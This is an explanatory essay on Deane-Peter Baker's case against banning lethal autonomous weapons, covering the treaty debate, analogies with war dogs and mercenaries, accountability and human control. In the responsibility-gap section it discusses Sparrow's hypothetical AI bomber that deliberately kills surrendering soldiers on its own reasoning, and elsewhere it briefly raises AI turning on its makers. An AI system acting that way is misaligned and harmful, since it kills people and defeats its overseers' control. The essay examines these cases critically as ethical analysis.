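# Deane-Peter Baker's Case Against Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons

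## The call for a ban and Baker's part in the debate

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), or autonomous weapon, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that harm civilians indiscriminately or cause needless suffering. States decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), argues in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) that the ethical objections to these weapons are significant but do not justify a ban, even taken together.

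### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Baker's essay *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), published in the online journal The Strategy Bridge, includes a photograph of the Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that defends warships against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx finds, tracks and fires at a missile faster than a sailor could react. According to the caption, lethal autonomous weapons are already in use, "depending on the definition".

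The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate is to uphold the law of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), as any weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC accepts that this definition includes existing defences against missiles, rockets and shells, along with some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Human Rights Watch also accepts, in *Killer Robots*, that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, though only for limited tasks, periods and places.

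Other writers reserve the term for newer weapons. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at the University of Notre Dame, describes machines that roam in search of targets unknown at launch and whose learning algorithms can override the limits their programmers first set. The Phalanx does not fit this description. Many governments must have had a similarly narrow definition in mind when they told the CCW that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) welcomed that assurance but thought it too easy to reverse.

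Under the broad definition, a complete ban would outlaw guns that navies already depend on, while under the narrow one it would be a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits a kind of weapon before it is in wide use. Stop Killer Robots acknowledges in its *Annual Report 2025* that states have still not agreed on a definition. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW who has campaigned for regulation since 2015, called the search for one a distraction in evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, *Written Evidence (AIW0026)* (2023), and pointed out that the UN treaties on nuclear weapons manage without one. He expects an informal consensus to permit missiles like the Royal Air Force's Brimstone, which needs no guidance after launch, but not weapons that run on their own for minutes, hours or days. Such a consensus may be enough for diplomats, but it helps less with the ethics, because an argument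 that works for a ship's gun may fail for a machine that hunts people.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty usually begin with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war. It requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and to take precautions before they attack. Writing for SafeGround, an Australian member of the Campaign, Sarah Caldwell argued in *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) that a machine that had learned to recognise guns might treat a child who picked one up from the ground as a combatant, whereas a soldier would see the difference. Caldwell also regards weighing military gain against civilian harm as a human judgement that nobody can program in advance.

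O'Connell worries that autonomous weapons would be unpredictable. A system programmed to target members of the Islamic State might learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because many of the same data fit both groups. The state watches them, detains them and calls them terrorists.

Another objection is that a machine should not choose to kill a human being at all. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, holds that weapons which process people through sensors "reduce people to objects". Caldwell holds that handing the decision to a machine is itself an affront to human dignity, and so would be wrong even if engineers built a machine capable of sound ethical judgements.

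Accountability is a more technical problem. A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine has no state of mind. A commander is responsible for a crime only if he or she knew of it or had reason to know. Caldwell argues that if nobody can foresee what an opaque learning system will do, there may be no one to hold responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

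Caldwell argues that the need to send troops deters governments from starting wars, so removing the troops makes war more likely and shifts its burden onto civilians. Caldwell also fears an arms race. Walsh expects cheap autonomous weapons to reach terrorists and rogue states before they are accurate enough for a responsible army to want them. Walsh also warns that two opposing autonomous forces could start a war in the way that trading programs cause flash crashes on the stock market, but without an exchange's ability to cancel the results afterwards.

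In 2018 the ICRC divided the ethical objections into those based on the limits of the technology and those that would hold however well the weapon worked. Baker adopted this division in the Strategy Bridge essay and called the first kind contingent. Contingent objections hold only while the technology has those limits, and Baker observed that they also vary with the setting. It may never be safe to let a machine pick out individual fighters in a crowded city, but it is much easier to imagine one that lawfully defends a ship against attacking aircraft. Contingent objections can still be strong, since states could reasonably prohibit a weapon for as long as its faults last.

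In a 2022 interview with UNSW, Baker divided the objections differently, separating worries about consequences from the view that letting a machine choose to kill is "simply fundamentally wrong". The two divisions do not match, because the worry that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start is about consequences but would apply even to a perfect weapon. It would probably grow stronger, since a government that trusted its machines would have less to fear from using them. The ICRC accordingly lists it among the objections that do not depend on the technology. In a footnote to the 2018 essay, Baker doubts that greater asymmetry between the two sides in a war is an ethical problem, because nothing in ethics obliges combatants to "fight stupid". That is a fair reply about asymmetry, but it does not address the concern about a lower threshold for war.

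### What the Campaign would prohibit

The Campaign formed in October 2012 and launched in public the following year. It now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. In 2020 Caldwell was still asking for a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". The coalition's present policy is a mixture of prohibitions and rules, and it covers every weapon that applies force on the basis of sensor inputs and not on an immediate human command. Within that range a treaty would prohibit:

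- systems that do not allow for meaningful human control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because the type of target or the area of the mission could change without human approval;
- systems that would target humans, even under human control.

The treaty would regulate the remaining autonomous weapons rather than ban them. Users would have to understand how a weapon works and the specific context in which they might use it, so that they could predict its effects. *Meaningful human control* is the degree of human control over force that many supporters want the law to require. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans*, which dates from around the time of Baker's book, also combines bans with regulation.

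Under this policy, a navy could presumably keep its Phalanx guns, which fire at missiles, if it followed the rules on control. A sentry gun that used sensors to select and shoot intruders would be illegal even with a human supervisor. The ICRC notes that weapons aimed at objects also kill people, such as a vehicle's crew or those standing near it, so the policy would still allow some lethal weapons.

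Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) that the Campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. For Baker's argument, the scope of the proposed ban matters more than the number of countries that support it. A critic who showed that a ban on all autonomous weapons would be unjustified would still have to answer the case for a narrower ban on weapons that target people, which rests largely on an objection of principle.

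### The claimed benefits and the replies

In the UNSW interview, Baker summarised the arguments that "proponents" make for the weapons. They say robots could do "dull, dangerous and dirty" jobs, so that an army would lose machines instead of soldiers. Robots also do not get scared, angry or confused, so they might use force less indiscriminately. Proponents also argue that a ban would not stop malign actors, who would gain an advantage over the states that obeyed it.

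In *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting* (2018), Baker compared autonomous weapons with artillery that saturates an area with high explosive. He argued that a well-designed autonomous weapon could apply extra criteria for what to hit, and so might follow the attacker's intent more closely than the shells do.

The ICRC does not find protecting soldiers a convincing argument for autonomy, because remote-controlled weapons also keep them out of harm's way. It makes an exception for threats that arrive too fast for humans to react, as in missile defence, and the Campaign would regulate systems of that kind rather than prohibit them. In 2018 the ICRC called the claim of greater precision contentious because it lacked supporting evidence, and added that precision depends on how people design and use a weapon.

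Walsh is willing to accept the claim about precision but still sees no need for full autonomy. A human operator could choose the target and fire, and the weapon would act on its own only to break off the attack if the target turned out not to be legitimate. Civilians would then benefit from the better sensors while a person kept control of the initial choice. This is a good reply when a person has the time and information to choose a target. But some weapons search for hidden or moving targets after launch, and the proposal would give up that military capability. The remaining dispute is about how much that capability is worth.

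O'Connell objects that the lawfulness of an attack must be settled before asking whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties. The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a weapon that began an unlawful attack would not make it lawful by aiming carefully. Within a lawful war, commanders must oversee operations or face criminal liability. O'Connell endorses four conditions for this oversight, proposed by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey: full awareness of the situation in a specific attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, the power to call the attack off, and time to deliberate. O'Connell accepts that these conditions amount to a ban on autonomous systems.

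Much of this reasoning assumes that the weapons learn and change after launch, but Baker expects many autonomous weapons to run on "relatively pedestrian algorithms". A missile with a fixed description of its target is far less likely to start a war on its own, though it may well fail to meet Sharkey's conditions.

O'Connell answers the claim that a ban would be pointless by arguing that states which deployed the weapons anyway would be breaking the law, and that new technology is no defence. This settles their legal position but not the military worry, since the side that kept the law could still lose. Walsh addresses that worry more directly. Walsh trusts the British armed forces to use AI responsibly with or without new rules, but wants a treaty because other states and armed groups will not. Walsh cites the precedent of chemical weapons, which states restricted in the Geneva Protocol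 of 1925 and regulated more strongly in a convention of 1993. Neither writer shows that a treaty would hold back a determined violator. But the argument that a ban would be pointless also has a gap, because it takes the spread of the weapons as a given, and a treaty is partly meant to slow that spread.

### Baker and the book

Baker wrote about the ethics of private military force before he turned to autonomous weapons. His *Just Warriors, Inc.* (2011) examined the moral objections to hiring mercenaries and armed private contractors, whom he calls by the neutral term "contracted combatants". From 2017 to 2019 he sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a network of researchers that gave non-partisan guidance to the national delegations in the UN debate. He says his book on autonomous weapons brings together views that emerged from the panel and from later policy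 work.

He also works closely with the armed forces. According to UNSW's *Professor Deane-Peter Baker*, he served on the expert panels for the Australian Defence Force's doctrines on ethics and on character, and contributes to ethics teaching on its staff courses. Australia's Special Operations Command chose him to design its ethics training after the Brereton report, the official inquiry into alleged war crimes by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. He convened the group that wrote the Canberra principles for the use of autonomous weapons, and leads research under contract to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His 2018 complaint that few participants in the debate have a strong grasp of military operations reflects this background.

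*Should We Ban Killer Robots?* is a short book of 140 pages for students, policymakers and general readers. It grew out of a chapter, *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), in which Baker proposed that autonomous weapons are better compared to mercenaries and military dogs than to the robots of science fiction. The book's first chapter introduces these comparisons, the second deals with trust and reliability, the third with control and accountability, and the fourth with motives and dignity. The chapter titles and the publisher's list of the challenges Baker considers do not include the risks that these weapons would make wars easier to start or cause an arms race. The thesis, as the publisher states it, is therefore mainly about whether using these weapons would be wrong, and less about whether their existence would lead states to fight more often.

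Baker also limits the book to autonomous weapons that lack general AI, meaning intelligence that matches or surpasses a human being's. Baker sees good reasons to be very cautious about arming systems with general AI, and thinks they would raise the separate question of whether the machine itself could bear legal and moral responsibility for what it did.

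## Comparing autonomous weapons with mercenaries and war dogs

Baker compares autonomous weapons with war dogs and mercenaries, two older examples of fighters that armies use but do not fully control. His book's argument begins by criticizing the comparisons people often make with science fiction, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks these comparisons mislead because both machines are intelligent enough to rebel, and the weapons he has in mind are not.

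The comparisons test whether critics apply their objections consistently. If critics object to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot bear guilt, the same objection applies to war dogs. If nobody thinks armies must therefore give up their dogs, the lack of guilt is not enough to justify a ban. A critic can reply by finding a relevant difference between dogs and machines, or by accepting that armies should not use dogs.

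In the abstract of *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker wrote that the comparisons show some of the most common objections to be "overstated, misguided, or otherwise dependent on outside circumstance". The chapter appeared in the collection *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, whose editors placed it under the heading "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons". The abstract's claim is more modest than the later book's, since it concerns only some of the objections rather than all of them together.

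### Combat assault dogs

Armies have used animals as weapons since antiquity. In the seventh century BC, the horsemen of Magnesia, a Greek city in what is now Turkey, released dogs to break up the enemy's ranks before they charged. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a bomb by pecking at the image of a ship. Another American project fitted bats with small incendiary devices for use against Japanese cities. An accidental release of armed bats started a fire at a US base that burned a hangar and a general's car. The project later ended when work on the atomic bomb took priority.

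Baker's most important animal example is the combat assault dog, which accompanies special forces. Its handler sends it into a building to look for the enemy, usually wearing a video camera, and its trainers have taught it to attack any armed person it finds. The handler chooses the building but not each person the dog attacks. Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, had already pointed out in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that a war dog fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, since it picks and attacks targets by itself.

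A war dog usually helps soldiers use lethal force rather than killing anyone itself, so Baker suggests thinking of it as part of a lethal combat system. He cites one unconfirmed newspaper report of an exception. According to the newspaper's source, gunmen ambushed a British special forces patrol in northern Syria in 2018, and the handler took off the dog's muzzle and directed it into a building the gunmen were firing from. The soldiers later found it standing over a dead gunman whose throat it had torn out.

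Baker knows of no published ethical objection to using these dogs, apart from concern for their safety and well-being. The Conversation's *Dogs of war* expresses that concern, complaining that military dogs are legally "equipment" at best, even though Australia has put a combat assault dog killed in Afghanistan on a medal. Baker sets the concern aside because he is not discussing the well-being of machines.

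The lack of other objections is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarah Caldwell worried that a machine might attack a child who had picked up a gun. A dog trained to attack anyone armed would presumably make the same mistake, so on this point the comparison supports Baker. But people may tolerate the risk with dogs because a bite is usually not fatal and the soldiers behind the dog still decide whether to shoot. They might object more if armies routinely sent dogs to kill on their own.

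### Three objections to mercenaries

To compare autonomous weapons with mercenaries, Baker returns to *Just Warriors, Inc.* and to two philosophical papers, one by Anthony Coady (1992) and the other by Tony Lynch and Adrian Walsh (2000). Both papers start from Machiavelli's *The Prince* and find three objections to mercenaries there: they are not bloodthirsty enough, they cannot be trusted because political power tempts them, and they fight from the wrong motives or without the right ones.

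Baker quickly dismisses Machiavelli's complaint that mercenaries are not bloodthirsty enough. Even if they did lack a killing instinct, that would hardly be a moral failing. If Machiavelli meant that they are ineffective, the proper words would be "feeble" or "hopeless", and neither describes a moral wrong. Baker finds more force in the opposite worry, that mercenaries may enjoy killing too much, which is a worry about motive.

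To the objection that mercenaries can't be trusted, Baker replies that national armies are at least as tempted to seize power. This is a fair answer about coups, but it doesn't address the more common fear that a hired fighter will desert or change sides for better pay.

Many people who disapprove of mercenaries object to their motive of fighting for money, and this objection is the hardest to dismiss. The comparison will not reassure someone who thinks that motive is wrong about autonomous weapons, so it is most useful to readers who already accept Baker's earlier defence of contracted combatants.

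### Trust, reliability and motive in machines

Machiavelli's fear of a coup does not apply to a simple targeting program, which has no political ambitions. But an autonomous weapon could still end up fighting for the other side. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) that an enemy could hack such a weapon and take complete control of it.

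Reliability also matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for Machiavelli's mercenaries, because a weapon that fails may kill civilians, while a soldier who fails to fight is merely useless. Baker's reply that ineffectiveness is not a moral failing therefore doesn't answer this concern. Dogs are the better comparison. Crootof considers animals "in many ways" the best analogy for autonomous weapons, because they act independently and unpredictably and nobody can teach them the law. Armies manage the risk by training the animals extensively and limiting their use.

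Training can go wrong with both war dogs and autonomous weapons. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German tanks ran on petrol. In battle the dogs sought out the Soviet tanks because they smelled familiar. An image-recognition system can fail in a similar way if its training images differ from those its camera captures in the field.

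Hipple argues that machines should be easier to trust than dogs, because engineers design a weapon's software and fail-safes, whereas a dog acts on a mix of conditioning and instinct that varies between animals. This is plausible for software with fixed rules. Toby Walsh observes, however, that people have little idea how very large machine-learning models work. Engineers' control over the design of such models gives much less assurance about how they will behave.

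Dog handling also suggests a demanding standard for autonomous weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* draws on a US Supreme Court case about whether police could rely on a trained dog's sense of smell to justify a search. The Court accepted the dog's certification and continued training as evidence of its reliability, and such training requires constant work with a handler. By the same reasoning, a weapon that learns would need continual training in realistic conditions, so an army could not test it once and leave it in a warehouse.

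The objection about motive is different because a machine has no motives. It feels no greed and takes no pleasure in killing, so the version of the objection that Baker thought stronger does not apply to it. But supporters of a ban complain that it also lacks mercy. Baker concludes that the objection does not justify a ban, and the comparison with dogs suggests one reason why. A dog has no notion of a just cause and attacks because someone trained it to, yet people judge the attack by the motives of those who sent it. This works better when a handler has a particular building and enemy in view than when a commander releases a weapon over a wide area without knowing whom it will find.

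### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, set out an influential version of the responsibility gap in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, an army that cannot meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who was responsible or why.

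Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human being who did this would face a charge of war crimes, so Sparrow looks for someone to charge:

- *The programmers* are to blame if they were negligent, but not if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns will also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
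- *The commanding officer* who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the punishment for a decision he or she did not control.
- *The machine* could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. It would then be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

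Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

Baker answers with the example of a dog's owner. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a teaching aid that British military ethicists produced with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, summarises it. An owner has a duty to train and restrain a dog, and remains accountable if it unexpectedly attacks someone. So does the handler of a police dog or combat assault dog that "goes rogue". The trainer or breeder may also have questions to answer. The authorities may kill the dog, but for public safety, not as a punishment. The ethicists add that a neighbour who leaves you a dog without mentioning that it dislikes postmen shares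 the blame if it attacks one, as a manufacturer presumably would for hiding a fault in a weapon.

Baker and Sparrow hardly disagree about simple weapons. Sparrow's example is a hypothetical bomber that has something like beliefs, desires and values, and revises them with experience. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery, and that the officer who uses them is responsible.

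The disagreement is real for more capable machines, and the dog is a good example for Baker because it also learns and makes choices. But the owner of a dog that kills a child is not usually guilty of murder, though the owner may have been negligent or may owe compensation. Crootof argues that it would be unjust to convict commanders of war crimes for acts of a machine that they could not predict, since the law should not punish people without guilt. She would instead make states pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault, a rule known as strict liability. She also finds it unclear whether anyone would be responsible under the law of war if a dog accidentally carried explosives under a school bus, although Karsten Nowrot thinks the handler would be. Baker's comparison therefore shows that someone can be answerable for the harm, but not that someone is guilty of the crime.

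Others have tried to close the gap by assigning responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a machine does. This removes much of the unfairness to the officer, who has agreed to it, but the relatives still don't learn why the machine fired. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, tries to provide that explanation as well in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*. Under his proposal, commanders would assign explicit weights to military gain and civilian harm, the system would log them, and the commander who set the weights would be accountable. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to the technology.

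Sparrow's own comparison, between autonomous weapons and child soldiers, offers another solution. Crootof observes that child soldiers create no accountability gap, because using them is itself a war crime and their commander is guilty of it. A treaty that made using autonomous weapons a crime would close the gap in the same way. Baker is right that a ban is not the only way to close it, but the alternatives depend on armies accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong.

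### Punishment and scale

Mercenaries raise no such problem, because a court can punish them. This matters to Baker's claim that the objections fail even when taken together. An autonomous weapon may kill without help and cannot be punished. Neither comparison covers this combination, since mercenaries can be punished and dogs, which cannot, seldom kill without help. The dog in Syria would be an example of both if the story is true, but one unconfirmed incident is a weak precedent.

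Crootof complains that both sides in the debate switch between treating these systems as weapons and treating them as combatants, whichever suits their case. Baker's use of two comparisons is more defensible. Crootof accepts that the best analogy can depend on the question, so a self-driving truck counts as a vehicle under a speed limit but perhaps as a driver after a crash. The method is sound for assessing one objection at a time, but it doesn't test how strong the objections are together.

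An army has to train each war dog and find it a handler, and it has to recruit and pay each mercenary. But Hipple, who favours autonomous weapons, notes that once engineers have mastered the programming for these weapons, they can reproduce it instantly "on an industrial scale". Hipple counts this as an advantage, and it does make machines more uniform than dogs, but it also means that one mistake in the software could appear in every copy.

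Walsh expects small, cheap machines to replace large crewed ones and to attack in swarms that only other autonomous systems could stop. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell that one person could use tiny anti-personnel robots to kill many thousands, which would make them a potential weapon of mass destruction. One person could not kill that many with dogs. Crootof adds that comparing autonomous weapons with a single fighter obscures the forms they may take, such as networks of sensors and vehicles, or malware with no body.

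Cheap machines also weaken the comparison with a dog's owner, because it depends on knowing who the owner is. Walsh notes that it is still uncertain who was responsible for drone attacks on Russia's Hmeimim airbase.

In the 2022 interview with UNSW, Baker partly answered the worry about numbers. He said that in the medium term, highly sophisticated systems would be expensive and therefore rare, while simple ones would have limited capabilities. Over the longer term, he expected the sophisticated systems to become cheaper and more common, and the simple ones to improve. On this view, the problem of scale would still arise, and how soon would depend on how fast the technology develops.

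### Baker's forecasts and the evidence since

Baker also said incorrectly in the interview that the UN believed autonomous weapons had already killed people "in the Yemen conflict". The document usually cited for this, the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), concerns Libya. In the passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" (a Turkish attack drone) had hunted down retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

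The panel wrote that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator. But KPBS (2021) reported that people can also operate the Kargu-2 manually. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied it could strike autonomously. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) says the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The interview thus names the wrong country and presents a possible event as established.

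Baker expected autonomous weapons to play little more than a supplementary role "for some time to come". In June 2026, Omand wrote that Russia and China had fielded weapons that use lethal force without a human approving each attack. Omand does not name the weapons or estimate how much of the fighting they do. In a *Book Review* for the Australian Army's research centre, Callum Hamilton and Benjamin Wood call AI in weapons systems "the new paradigm for major militaries", but they include AI that only assists a human operator. Baker's forecast may still be correct, although autonomous weapons are now closer to ordinary military use than he suggested.

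Baker's assumptions about AI have held up less well. In 2022 he wrote that AI was "nowhere near" the general intelligence that would let machines turn on their makers. The field has moved quickly, as Omand's change of mind shows. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Omand now thinks it should be possible to train an AI to apply moral constraints, because of generative AI, AI agents and systems capable of complex coding.

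Weapons already in the field do not necessarily run on such models. Many probably still use the "relatively pedestrian algorithms" that Baker expected, which are enough for a drone to recognise the shape of a tank. But if armies put general-purpose AI into weapons, they will have machines of a kind that Baker left out of his argument, closer to Sparrow's bomber. Such a machine could reason about its targets far better than any dog and still be unable to bear responsibility for choosing them.

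## Human control and human dignity

In two 2018 essays, Baker compared autonomous weapons with bombs, torpedoes and artillery. He argued that critics hold autonomous weapons to standards that nobody applies to these accepted weapons. One essay is about how much control a person must have over an attack, and the other is about whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

### Meaningful human control and MADOC

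In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch defines meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets, and calls for it both in each attack and in the operation as a whole. At least nine states referred to human control at the CCW in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015, but they did not agree on what it meant. The Czech delegation, which supported the idea, said the challenge was to establish what it would entail. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the term a placeholder and tried to give it more precise content.

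Baker finds the term "meaningful human control" unhelpful because he cannot see how "meaningless" control would be control at all. Roff and Moyes (2016) had already suggested an answer in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. A person who presses a fire button because a computer gives a signal, without understanding the situation, does make the weapon fire, but Roff and Moyes do not count this as human control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" excludes such cases, although it leaves open how much understanding is enough.

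Baker's alternative is the Morally Appropriate Degree of Control (MADOC). The greater a weapon's potential for causing unjustified harm, the more control its user must have. The required degree also depends on context, which Baker explains by comparing police officers with soldiers. Many police officers now carry essentially the same rifles as soldiers, and the bullets do the same damage, but police rifles usually cannot fire automatically. Automatic fire gives the shooter less control over where each round lands. A soldier in combat can sometimes accept that and still meet the MADOC, but a police officer almost never could.

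Baker gives no method for deciding what level of control is appropriate, so "appropriate" needs defining as much as "meaningful" does. His term is also close to "appropriate human judgment", which the United States and Israel preferred at the CCW. Human Rights Watch thought that this phrase seemed meant to express the same idea as "meaningful human control", but that "control" was more likely than "judgment" to include the power to reverse a machine's decision.

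Baker and the ICRC also want human control for different reasons. The ICRC wants enough to keep people morally responsible for each decision to use force, whereas Baker wants enough to match the risk of unjustified harm. For a weapon that rarely made mistakes, Baker's standard might require little control, while the ICRC's would still require a good deal.

### Who can hear a target's tone of voice?

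Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers often depend on "subtle cues, such as tone of voice and body language" to tell legitimate targets from civilians and from enemies who are wounded or surrendering. In December 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) repeated the argument and added facial expressions to these cues.

Baker replies that very few of the people who select targets today can pick up cues such as tone of voice. An infantry soldier at a checkpoint sometimes can, but a sniper watching over it cannot hear the people there, and the pilot of a Reaper drone sees the target only through cameras under the aircraft. A jet pilot who drops a 500-pound bomb on a building that intelligence has identified as an insurgent command post has none of these cues, yet nobody concludes that she lacks proper control. Requiring such cues for every attack would rule out almost all weapons that attack from a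 distance. Baker suspects that years of television coverage of counterinsurgency have led commentators to treat the restraints of that kind of war as normal for every war.

These examples show that the person who fires does not always need to read the target's demeanour. But in each case someone has judged the particular target. The sniper can see raised hands through the scope, and the jet pilot relies on analysts who decided that this building was a command post. If a weapon selects people after launch, no human makes that judgement about the person it finds. The Human Rights Watch argument is therefore much stronger against machines that target individuals than against those that target radars or submarines.

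### Specific and generalised targeting

In its 2018 report, the ICRC distinguished between specific and generalised targeting. With a human-controlled or remote-controlled weapon, a person chooses a specific target or group of targets to attack at that moment, such as one armoured vehicle at the corner of a particular street. The user of an autonomous weapon instead gives it a technical description, or signature, and limits where and when it may operate. The weapon might then attack any armoured vehicle that fits the signature within those limits. The ICRC wrote that such a user arguably does not apply their intent to each specific attack. It added that a human who finds a target matching the description can still decide not to fire.

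Baker agrees that this describes the Harop, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. A person can operate the Harop remotely, but in its autonomous mode it searches for the radio emissions of air defence systems. When it detects one, it homes in on the signal and explodes. Nobody has told it to attack a particular radar at a particular moment. "But so what?" Baker asks, since accepted weapons often fail the same test. He gives two examples:

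- *The Mk 46 torpedo* has been in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew member launches one after a brief sonar contact, and it uses its own sonar to find a submarine. If there are two enemy submarines nearby, it may hit the one that nobody had detected. Baker says the operator intended it to hit any submarine within range, and nobody has ever complained that she was not applying her intent.
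- *Counter-battery fire* is artillery fire aimed at the enemy's artillery. A radar tracks incoming shells and works out where they came from. The gunners who fire back do not know exactly which people and vehicles are near the enemy guns, but they intend to hit all of them.

The artillery example is weaker than the torpedo example. The gunners choose a particular place and moment, and the ICRC's test allows for a group of targets, so counter-battery fire seems to pass it. The Mk 46 torpedo is a real problem for the ICRC. Its operator has a particular contact in mind, which the user of a Harop may not, but she does not control which submarine the torpedo hits and cannot decide to spare one it has found.

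The ICRC nevertheless kept the distinction. According to its *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), a sensor and a generalised "target profile" trigger the strike, and the user does not choose or even know the specific target.

Baker thinks the ICRC's underlying concern is about what people must know before they kill in war, not what they intend. He accepts this concern as legitimate, but argues that autonomous weapons must be held to the same standard as the weapons armies already use.

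States could also hold old and new weapons to the same standard by tightening the rules on the old ones. They did this with landmines, which the Pentagon's law of war manual describes as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because the victim sets them off. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibited them. The treaty still allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, and Human Rights Watch takes this as evidence that human control was a key factor in deciding what to ban. Baker's comparison with the Mk 46 therefore works only if people still find the torpedo acceptable once they notice how little control its operator has.

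### A torpedo at sea and a machine in a city

MADOC helps explain why they probably will. Sparrow (2016) notes in *Robots and respect* that there are few civilian targets in anti-submarine warfare. A torpedo covers a limited area and runs for minutes, so what the operator knew at launch is likely to still be true when it strikes. The ICRC contrasts a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering, during which much more can change. The main danger is that the torpedo will find a neutral or friendly submarine. The operator can reduce this risk before launch by finding out which submarines are in range, so MADOC requires little control afterwards.

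An anti-personnel weapon in a city would have to recognise enemy fighters while excluding those who had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight, and a person's status can change from one moment to the next. Sparrow points out that it would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even a real rifle would not prove that someone was a fighter, because in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. An unconscious soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. With civilians all around, the MADOC might be so high that a person would have to approve each attack, and the weapon would then no longer be autonomous.

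The low number of civilians, the small area and the short running time explain most of the difference, and none of them is a fixed property of the weapon. A torpedo that could also attack surface ships and waited for a month outside a busy port would need much more control than a Mk 46, even if its software were just as reliable.

The law has set limits of this kind before. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target, and unanchored mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The convention is a weak precedent because it applies only if every state in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although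 it has influenced customary law on sea mines. Still, the convention shows that states accepted torpedoes on condition that they became harmless after missing.

MADOC would support similar limits on autonomous weapons, such as a maximum area, a maximum running time and a restricted list of targets. It might even support a ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons in populated places, if almost every use of them there fell short of the required control. Baker could reply that a fixed rule would also cover unusual cases, such as a city that all civilians had fled. Supporters of a treaty could answer that a commander in battle has strong reasons to decide that little control is necessary. Both sides can accept MADOC and still disagree about who should apply it. The Canberra principles also make control depend on context.

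### The dignity objection

Killing an enemy soldier who is still fighting is normally justified in war, so it does not count as unjustified harm under MADOC. An autonomous weapon that never hit a civilian might therefore need very little human control. People who make the dignity objection disagree, because they think it matters how the soldier dies and not only whether he was a lawful target. They object on principle, so better technology would not resolve their objection.

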